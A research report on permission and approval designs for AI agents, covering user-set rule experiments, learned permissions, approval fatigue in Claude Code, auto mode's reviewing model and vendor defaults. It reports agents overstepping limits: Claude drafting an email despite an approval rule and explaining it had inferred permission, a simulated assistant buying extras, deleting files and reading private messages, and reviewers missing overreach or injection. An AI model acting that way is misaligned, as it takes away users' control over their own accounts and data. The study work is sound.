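Strict enforcement can't fix a faulty rule. If a model translates the owner's instruction into a rule that covers deleting but not archiving, the software will reliably let the agent archive everything. Several of the systems combine model-predicted rules with deterministic checks. This saves users from writing rules, but they may not know which rules the system has set for them.

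Michael and Roesner found three common aims in the 21 proposed systems: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and deterministic enforcement. None fully achieved all three. Eleven had formally defined rules, but none had a proof that its enforcement code was correct. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. An owner who notices a bad rule halfway through a clean-up needs to be able to change it immediately.

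The survey also covers five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 with a test Gmail account or a folder of files. These agents were better than the research proposals at letting users change permissions later. But they tended either to prompt the user often or to leave the decision to an automated review that the user could barely see or control.

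It can be hard to tell whether a permission is enforced. Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to require approval before it created an email draft, but it created one without asking. The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the product's code, but they reproduced the result at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the user had chosen what looked like a fixed rule, and a model apparently decided when it applied.

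Michael and Roesner also found no way to revoke folder permissions inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Once a user let the agent read or delete files in a folder, it kept that permission whenever the user reopened that session. As far as they could tell, the user would have to change the permission through the operating system, where that was possible, or uninstall the app.

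## An experiment with user-set rules

Even when permissions are enforced, they work well only if the rules behind them are good. In August 2026, Yan tested what happens when users choose the rules themselves. The 113 participants were US residents from outside the software industry, and each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day.

The assistant sorted out email and a calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for those tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and read the person's private messages. No attacker had tricked it into any of the seven.

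Participants worked under one of three designs:

- Approving every action: 34 people got an approval prompt for each of the 18 actions.
- Automated review: 44 people worked with a reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 5, which had assessed each action before the study in the light of the day's tasks. It let eight actions run and passed ten to the person.
- User-set rules: 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the journey time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

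The prompts had the same plain wording in all three designs. The table gives averages per person.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, user-set rules blocked a share of overreach 20.1 percentage points lower than requiring approval for every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person in a single day. The share blocked was also 14.5 points lower than with automated review (3.2 to 25.8).

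Nearly all the required work went ahead in every design. People who approved each action let through 94.1% of it, and people with automated review let through 96.9%. Completion was also high with user-set rules.

The rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action. They saved much less time, because people spent roughly half a minute choosing them. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, but the interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost, so the rules may have saved no time. The saving should grow over weeks of use, because people would set the rules once and benefit from them every day.

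The figure for automated review reflects the participants' decisions more than the model's performance. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but it could only refer them to participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the required actions, including the ride to the airport.

### Why the rules blocked less

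Participants set 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask", which left the decision for later. Another 16 were "never", and only 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

These 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The agent asked about the remaining 199, and people approved 133 of them. In all, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and people had explicitly approved nine in ten of them.

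The firm rules helped a little, and the shortfall with user-set rules came entirely from how people answered the prompts. People who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of the overreach they saw, while people with user-set rules approved 66.8%. If the second group had approved overreach at the first group's rate, their rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than asking about every action did.

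It's not clear why they answered so differently. Approval fatigue is an unlikely reason, since the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. Some of the gap arose because people who chose "never" for private information, for instance, didn't see prompts about it, which left less cautious people to answer them. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because the assistant read private messages for 19 (54%) of all 35 people who set rules, including those whose rule settled the matter, compared with 35% of people asked to approve every action. Perhaps choosing rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the study didn't collect their reasons.

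Many also approved things they had earlier rejected. Before the day began, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do, such as whether it should buy an optional extra that nobody had asked for. People with user-set rules later got prompts for 56 overreach actions of kinds they had marked "never", and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds once they saw a price and a purpose. Others may have meant only that the assistant shouldn't act alone, since each question asked whether it should go ahead "on its own". The page, however, defined "never" as blocking the action without asking.

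Many people chose "Ask", perhaps because it looks like a cautious option between the other two. Choosing it postponed the decision until the assistant proposed a specific action, which often sounded helpful. The invented example earlier in this report assumed that people stop 60% of wrong actions at a prompt. People who had to approve every action stopped close to that share, but people with user-set rules stopped only 33%.

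### Spending, posting, deleting and reading

The seven overreach actions were of different kinds, and the approval rates show which ones people resisted. For user-set rules, the rates include only people whose rule was "ask".

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated review | User-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
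| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People were most wary of the public post, which lets strangers know that someone is away from home. Almost half of those with an "ask" rule still approved it. The price of a purchase made little difference, at least between $12 and $25.

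Permanence seems to have made little difference either. Among people who were asked to approve every action, 12 of 34 allowed the insurance and 12 allowed the deletion. The insurance could cost them $12 at most, whereas a permanently deleted timesheet can't be restored, and its owner might need it in a dispute over pay. People were told in the prompt that the deletion was permanent, so they either overlooked this or didn't think an old timesheet was worth keeping.

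Nobody had asked for the phone call, but it is a doubtful example of overreach because few people would object to an assistant confirming their flight. Excluding the call, the approval rates are 32% for approving every action, 40% for automated review and 61% for user-set rules, so the gap doesn't depend on how the call is classified.

Private information is the clearest case where most people passed up a rule that would have helped them. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Ten people chose it, two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". But they couldn't know which actions would come up, and an assistant that may never open a private message is less useful in ordinary life.

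In the other categories, a firm rule would have done some harm. A rule of "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride, while "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Deletion had the same problem, since the assistant had good reason to delete a duplicate itinerary but not the timesheet. The study's totals imply that six people set a firm rule for deletion and that five of them chose "allow". Those five may have been thinking of junk mail.

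### How much weight the experiment can bear

The day was a scripted simulation. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average, and participants could not lose real money, documents or friends. People may be more careful with their own bank accounts. They may also be less careful in real use, because prompts arrive while they are doing something else, whereas in the study their only job was to supervise.

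Yan is the sole author and paid for the study independently. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to an ethics board. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation did not involve any of their real accounts.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later recruited extra people for user-set rules alone to even out the groups. These extra recruits don't explain the result, because among the 94 people from the random phase, user-set rules still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action (interval 9.8 to 40.2), although only 16 of those people had set rules.

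The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the difference between user-set rules and approving every action remained reliable, but the difference between user-set rules and automated review did not. Yan had predicted before the experiment that rules would save time and would match people's earlier preferences better than automated review, but neither prediction held.

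This version of user-set rules, with four broad categories and an easy "ask" option, gave weaker protection than a prompt for everything. The experiment can't show that writing one's own rules makes anyone careless, because the designs differed in several ways at once, including when people made decisions and how broad those decisions were. Participants didn't notice the weaker protection. They reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them.

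A real product would also have to work out which rule applies to which action. Yan matched rules to the 18 actions by hand, and separately built a prototype that sorts an agent's tools into categories based on their descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The test included no deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker would use.

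### Learning a person's preferences

Instead of asking people to write rules, an agent could infer them from past decisions, but only if those decisions follow a pattern. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, examined this for decisions about whether an assistant may pass a piece of personal data to a tool such as a travel-booking service.

The experiment had 205 participants in the United States, two of whom were excluded for invalid responses. Each participant received 20 scenarios from a pool of 65 that ranged from entertainment to finance. For each piece of data, participants could always share it, share it this time and decide again next time, withhold it this time and decide again next time, or never share it. In a quarter of the scenarios, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

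On average, people chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so they gave a permanent answer to about 45%. In Yan's study, only 19% of the rules were firm. People may find it easier to decide on a request for one piece of data for one purpose than on a whole category, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

People's choices depended heavily on context. They chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but for only 22.2% of those about finance. Their choices also varied widely within a single area. For travel, they gave permanent access to calendar data 43.9% of the time and to files in cloud storage 17.8% of the time, because the files were documents such as passport scans. A rule for "travel data" would be too coarse for the same reason that Yan's rule for "deleting something" was.

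Individuals were fairly consistent where little was at stake. In entertainment and smart-home data, about 85% of participants in each case either allowed everything or refused everything. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did so. Participants' choices were also somewhat similar to one another's. When Wu and colleagues compared pairs of participants who had seen the same requests, about 70% of the pairs agreed on at least 60% of the data.

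But consistent choices weren't always good ones. When people wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. They also withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of cases where the task required them.

### How well a model predicted the choices

Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these decisions. One part works like an online shop's recommendations. It finds people who made similar choices before and assumes their choices will stay similar. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the more confident of those predictions, along with the person's own past decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. It predicts whether the person would share the data and gives a confidence score.

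The system was right 85.1% of the time. When it decided only if its confidence was high, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the rest to the user.

With no record of a person's decisions, accuracy fell to 66.9%. This was slightly less accurate than always predicting that the person would share, since 69% of the decisions in the data were to share. Including the person's decisions from one to four scenarios raised accuracy to 77.7%. A new user would therefore have to answer some prompts before the predictions became useful.

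The main type of error also varied by domain. In finance, the system wrongly predicted a refusal for 28.3% of the data that people were willing to share. For payment details the figure was 87.5%, which would cause many needless prompts or failed purchases. With social data, such as information for a messaging or dating app, the system more often made the opposite mistake and would have shared 23.3% of what people wanted to keep private.

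These figures all exclude answers in which the person wanted to decide again next time. The system learned only from "always" and "never" answers, and Wu and colleagues tested it only on those. That makes sense for a first test, because a firm answer gives the system something definite to predict. But more than half of the original answers weren't firm, and the people in Yan's study chose "ask" four times out of five. The 85% accuracy on firm answers doesn't show how the system would handle the rest.

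Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, used the same data for a harder test. Their model had to distinguish "always share" decisions from all others for 51 people whose past decisions it had never seen, using only their background and attitudes. Given a random "always share" decision and a random decision of another kind, it would rank the two correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Age, habits and opinions are evidently a weak basis for deciding what an agent may share without asking.

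### Six assistants and no real users

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system in which researchers can swap one permission design for another while keeping the agent and its tasks the same. It compares six "permission assistants", components that decide when and how to involve the user, across three scenarios.

Brigham and colleagues started from the premise that a model often lacks the fact it needs to decide. If someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, the sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and only the user may know which. The model cannot work this out from the message. The results fit this view, since input from the user could greatly strengthen privacy and security. Help from a model could also make the user's decisions less tiring, but no design was best in every scenario.

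One of the six assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule, which is close to what Yan's participants had to do in advance. According to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one. For example, someone who lets the agent send reunion details to a cousin hasn't necessarily agreed to let it send them to everyone with the same surname.

But the "users" in these tests were three kinds of simulated responder, and real people are hard to simulate. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could imitate the privacy choices of 1,000 real people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. Each model received a description of a person and predicted that person's answers, mostly on four- or five-point scales. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers. Larger models and more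 reasoning hardly helped, and people with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to imitate.

Brigham and colleagues didn't try to reproduce particular individuals, so this doesn't invalidate their comparison. Researchers can use a simulated responder to test, for instance, what happens to a design if its user approves everything, but not to find out how many users will do so.

### Would learned permissions have blocked more?

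Yan's participants lacked rules that were both firm and narrow. The system could learn such rules, and Yan suggests how. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. The user would confirm the rule before it took effect. This approach would also have suited the deletions, since a rule could allow the removal of duplicates without covering anything else.

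However, such a system learns from approvals, and the approvals in Yan's experiment were a poor guide to what people wanted. Of the 23 people who got a prompt about reading their private messages, 17 said yes, although the task gave the assistant no reason to look. Software that treated those answers as preferences would propose a rule allowing it to read private messages without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. People may also say yes carelessly when asked to confirm a new rule, and that answer would then cover every later action of that kind.

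Better predictions wouldn't solve this. Wu and colleagues scored their system on whether it matched the person's choice, so sharing data the task didn't need counted as correct if the person would have shared it too. A system that perfectly predicted the choices of the people in Yan's study would have approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them.

Learned permissions would not necessarily save many prompts either. At the high-confidence setting, the system settled about a quarter of the requests it received, while Yan's crude categories removed about 40% of the prompts. The comparison is loose because Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing, not payments, posts or deletions.

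Overreach depends on the task as well as on the person. Yan's reviewing model was given the task but no information about the participants' preferences, and it flagged all seven overreach actions. An agent could use both kinds of information. It might book the $35 ride without asking, because the task requires a ride and its owner always allows small travel payments. It would still ask about the lounge pass, also a small travel payment, because the task doesn't require one. None of these studies tested that combination, and about a third of the people who approved every action would have bought the lounge pass anyway.

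## How approval habits change with use

Yan's participants supervised an assistant for about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how months of approval prompts affect a person. The largest published record of such long-term effects comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked before each of those actions by default, though users could turn the prompts off.

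Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other firms' software that runs on Anthropic's models. The researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with no prompts. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, so one session can contain many turns.

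These figures may overstate how much any one person changed. The auto-approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to turn off approval prompts from the start. Anthropic also points out that everyone started with the prompts on, so part of the rise may come from users finding the setting they already wanted.

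The agent sometimes stopped on its own to ask the user something. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Only 11% of these stops were requests for approval before an action. More often, the agent asked the user to choose between approaches (35%) or asked for test results or other diagnostic information (21%).

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial, independent check on Anthropic's figures. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. In another 45.7% of turns, they objected after the agent had stopped, usually to correct it or report a failure. Counting only interruptions therefore misses most of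 users' objections.

### Inattention or a different kind of supervision

The rise in auto-approval could mean that people stop paying attention as they get used to the agent. Anthropic thinks it more likely that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, interrupting when something goes wrong. Its main evidence is that interruptions rise along with auto-approval.

The rise in interruptions shows that many experienced users are still at their desks, but not that they would notice a harmful command in time. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because the agent already pauses at each prompt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to stop it. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% were because the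 agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Researchers would have to follow the same people for months and know which of the agent's actions were wrong to tell the two explanations apart. People who had stopped paying attention would catch fewer bad actions overall and find the damage later, while people who had changed how they supervise would catch fewer at approval prompts but stop the rest soon afterwards. Approval rates can't distinguish the two, because they also rise when the agent improves.

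*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 programmers over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects, for 11,429 reviews in total. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of code by human authors fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone.

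Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers were looking less closely. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults. The researchers had no measure of whether the code got better, so they couldn't rule out that reviewers had good reason to approve more of it.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command.

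Testers' refusals of a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The agent can't have earned this trust, because the command was dangerous whenever it appeared. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Most testers missed the danger even early on, so repetition explains only part of the failure. They also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful.

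In this report's earlier invented example of a harmful public post, asking was better than notifying as long as people caught at least about 12% of the bad posts. The testers began above that level and ended below it. A post in plain English is easier to judge than a computer command, but even a high-stakes prompt can be worse than a notice if it comes after 50 others.

Some prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, found that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

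The experiment tested only people who were answering prompts. Nobody has published a comparable test of experienced users who have turned the prompts off and are watching the agent work, so Anthropic's interpretation could still be right.

### What programmers report about themselves

The study *Let the Agent Do It?* covers both habits from the users' side. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

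Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend not to admit this. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline said they didn't read anything.

Their decisions depended on what the agent asked to do and where. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow an action that only read data, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Two-thirds were less likely to approve something that didn't fit the task. People can apply these tests without reading every prompt in full, as long as they notice what kind of prompt each one is.

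The survey also supports both readings of Anthropic's figures. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents worked, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many people probably do both, depending on the task. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, and described their own behaviour. The paid testers' results suggest caution about such descriptions.

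### A model that answers the prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode, a form of automated review, in March 2026 in response to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users were approving 93% of prompts at that time, and by August the company put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were fine. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

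Auto mode sorts the agent's actions before anyone reviews them. Actions that only read files or search them go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can check and reverse later. Narrow standing rules still apply, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes. Everything else goes to a reviewing model, which works in two stages:

1. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
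2. If the answer is to block, it looks at the same action again and reasons through it before deciding.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse might sway it. OpenClaw's reviewer apparently doesn't receive even the user's request. By default, the reviewing model treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewing model should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

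Unlike the reviewing model in Yan's experiment, auto mode usually doesn't involve the user when it refuses an action. It sends the refusal back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The user gets a prompt only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This means fewer interruptions, but it can leave users unsure what a refusal achieved. One of the interviewed practitioners had turned down several requests from a different agent, OpenAI's Codex, when it stopped asking for approval and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with those refusals.

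### How often the reviewing model is wrong

In Anthropic's tests, the first version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

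In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a request to clean up some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. A personal agent's reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "sort out Friday's dinner" as permission to cancel the booking.

The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about 20 times as many as the two stages together. Anthropic accepted more misses with the two stages so that far fewer actions would be blocked needlessly.

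*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because agents could do damage by editing project files, which the reviewing model doesn't check. Ji and colleagues describe this as a stress test on a different workload, so the result doesn't contradict the 17% figure.

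Auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's August experiment, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and they stopped only six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

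Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval on for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, the manual sessions would contain more harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

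The company was measuring its own product, and it published the August results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most paid plans. It has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping, and it argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, did help it find weaknesses. After the company made changes, the share of Apollo's simulated attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

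Whether auto mode is better than manual approval depends on how carefully the user reviews actions. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, but the August experiment suggests that few people do so for long.

### Code compared with payments and messages

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and version control, which stores earlier copies of a project, makes most bad edits easy to reverse. It is therefore reasonable to let an agent work without asking for approval and then check the result. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. It looked at actions by other firms' software running on its models, nearly half of them in software engineering, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action was an email to a customer, and personal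 agents send emails routinely.

People may therefore be slower to turn off prompts when an agent handles their money or writes to their friends. In the practitioner survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, even though they use agents for work. A personal agent needs that access to be of much use.

The testers' 13.6% may also underestimate how well people check a personal agent. A prompt to pay a restaurant £120 is easier to understand than a computer command, and an agent that runs errands may ask five times a day instead of 50 times in an afternoon. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of overreach when given 18 prompts in plain language. Nobody has yet published records showing whether that figure changes after a year of daily use.

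Some engineers exclude certain actions from automatic approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when Claude is working on live systems. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. He doesn't like Claude to "just act on my behalf" with another person.

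## The defaults that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ship with

Magnussen had to set up that exception himself. Someone who never changes a personal agent's settings gets the vendor's defaults, which differ among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In autumn 2026, Google's agent was designed to ask before sending an email, while Claude's browser agent could send one without asking unless its own safety check flagged it.

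The three companies revise their help pages every few weeks. OpenAI shows when it last updated a page, but Anthropic and Google don't, so the dates given for their pages are days when the pages read as described.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT reaches a person's email, files and other services through connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, updated around 28 August 2026, sets out four permission levels:

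- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything in the app.
- Allow read actions: it reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- Allow low-risk actions: it carries out low-risk actions without asking. Higher-risk actions may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- Allow all actions: it carries out any action the app supports without asking.

OpenAI's default is "Allow low-risk actions", which another setting or an employer's policy can override. OpenAI leaves "allow all actions" off the standard menus for a whole account or workplace. The option may still appear for a single app or connected account, so a user who wants no prompts has to turn them off one service at a time.

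In ChatGPT, an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending a message or invitation, creating or deleting a file, editing a record, changing security settings, making a purchase and sharing health or financial data. These cover most of what people want a personal agent to do, so the default is close to asking before making any change. But OpenAI gives no examples of low-risk actions, so a user can't tell whether ChatGPT would ask before moving a dentist's appointment, even though that means editing a record.

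Users can change the setting in the middle of a task, from the approval prompt. Besides allowing or denying one action, the prompt may offer "allow low-risk actions" or "always allow". Tapping either one also sets a rule for later actions with the same account. OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" to members of managed workplaces, or for actions that need additional safety review.

ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes their laptop, has separate settings. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, ChatGPT asks by default before it visits a new website. The user can instead let it check addresses itself or allow every site, though OpenAI advises against allowing every site. Even on a site it has permission to visit, ChatGPT is designed to ask again before making a payment, a booking or another commitment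 that would be hard to reverse.

The browser in the desktop app also asks before it deletes data, sends messages or shares personal information, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* from late August. Before sending sensitive information, ChatGPT tells the user what it will send, where and why, even if they have already approved the task.

A third group of settings applies to files and commands on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its page on permissions, described three modes as of 3 September:

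- Ask for approval: ChatGPT can edit files in its current workspace but asks before it goes outside that workspace or uses the internet.
- Auto-review: the boundary stays the same, but requests to cross it go to automated review.
- Full access: ChatGPT can edit any file and run commands with internet access, without approval.

The mode that asks first is always available. To use either of the looser modes, a user has to turn it on in the app's settings and then select it from the menu, so nobody is likely to do so by accident.

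In September 2026, OpenAI added dots, agents that work in the background all day. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that they come with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and that their background research is read-only. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026) reports that users can add rules that let a dot act independently, require approval or block an action. Yan's participants had the same three choices. Neither the Engadget nor the Digital Trends article lists the built-in rules.

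### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* described three modes as of 12 November 2026. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action or, in the older version of its side panel, asks the user to approve a plan and a list of websites. Automatic mode relies on an automated review that Anthropic calls a safety check. In skip mode, Claude acts without pausing and without automated review.

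The newer side panel, which runs as a Claude Cowork session, defaults to automatic mode. If the user picks another mode, the panel keeps that choice. Anthropic advises people to watch the work closely, or consider returning to manual mode, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. Its advice about messages is more cautious than its default, and to follow that advice, a user has to know before starting a task that it will involve a message.

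Some limits hold in every mode. Claude may not make purchases or financial transactions, create accounts, handle sensitive card or identity data, change system files, or follow instructions it finds in emails or web pages. It needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations, enter potentially sensitive information into a website or delete anything permanently.

Neither list includes sending a message or publishing a post. In automatic mode, both depend on the safety check. Anthropic gives data leaks and prompt injection as examples of what the check looks for, so it may well let through a tactless reply to a friend.

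Anthropic's pages contradict each other on some points. As of 21 November, *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibited Claude from entering sensitive data, but the permissions guide allows it with approval. The guide also describes the newer panel as standard on paid plans, while the safety page describes it as still coming to Pro subscribers. Pro subscribers therefore can't tell from these two pages which default applies to them.

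It is also unclear which bans are enforced permissions. Software outside the model can reliably block a listed website. But a ban on following instructions in web pages works only if the model or the classifiers that screen its input detect those instructions, and both can miss them. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% in internal tests that combined known techniques, but acknowledges that an attacker with a new technique might do better.

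### Gemini

Google describes no similar choice of modes for Gemini Spark, its personal agent. The user decides whether to turn Spark on and which apps to connect, and Google decides when it asks. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, as of 24 October 2026, Gemini is designed to ask before it sends communications, changes the user's data, makes a purchase or submits a web form. The one stated exception is that it can make bulk changes to private items in Google Tasks, a to-do list, without confirmation.

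Scheduled tasks make the rule harder to interpret. *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), Google's announcement for Australian users, suggests an instruction that tells Spark to look for local events every Friday and "go ahead and add them to my calendar" if it highly recommends them. Adding an event changes the user's data, but Google doesn't explain whether the original instruction counts as confirmation or Spark asks again each Friday. It does warn that someone who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

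Stopping Spark can take more than one attempt, even when the user is watching. If they click "stop" in the Chrome side panel, Gemini stops browsing there but may continue with a remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, they have to click a separate stop button in Spark's text box. Yue had a similar problem with her inbox.

Auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini operate websites in Chrome, is more cautious about payments. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, as of 26 August, Gemini hands over to the user for steps such as finalising a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. It is meant to ask before sending communications, submitting forms or scheduling events. But Google lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes Gemini can make.

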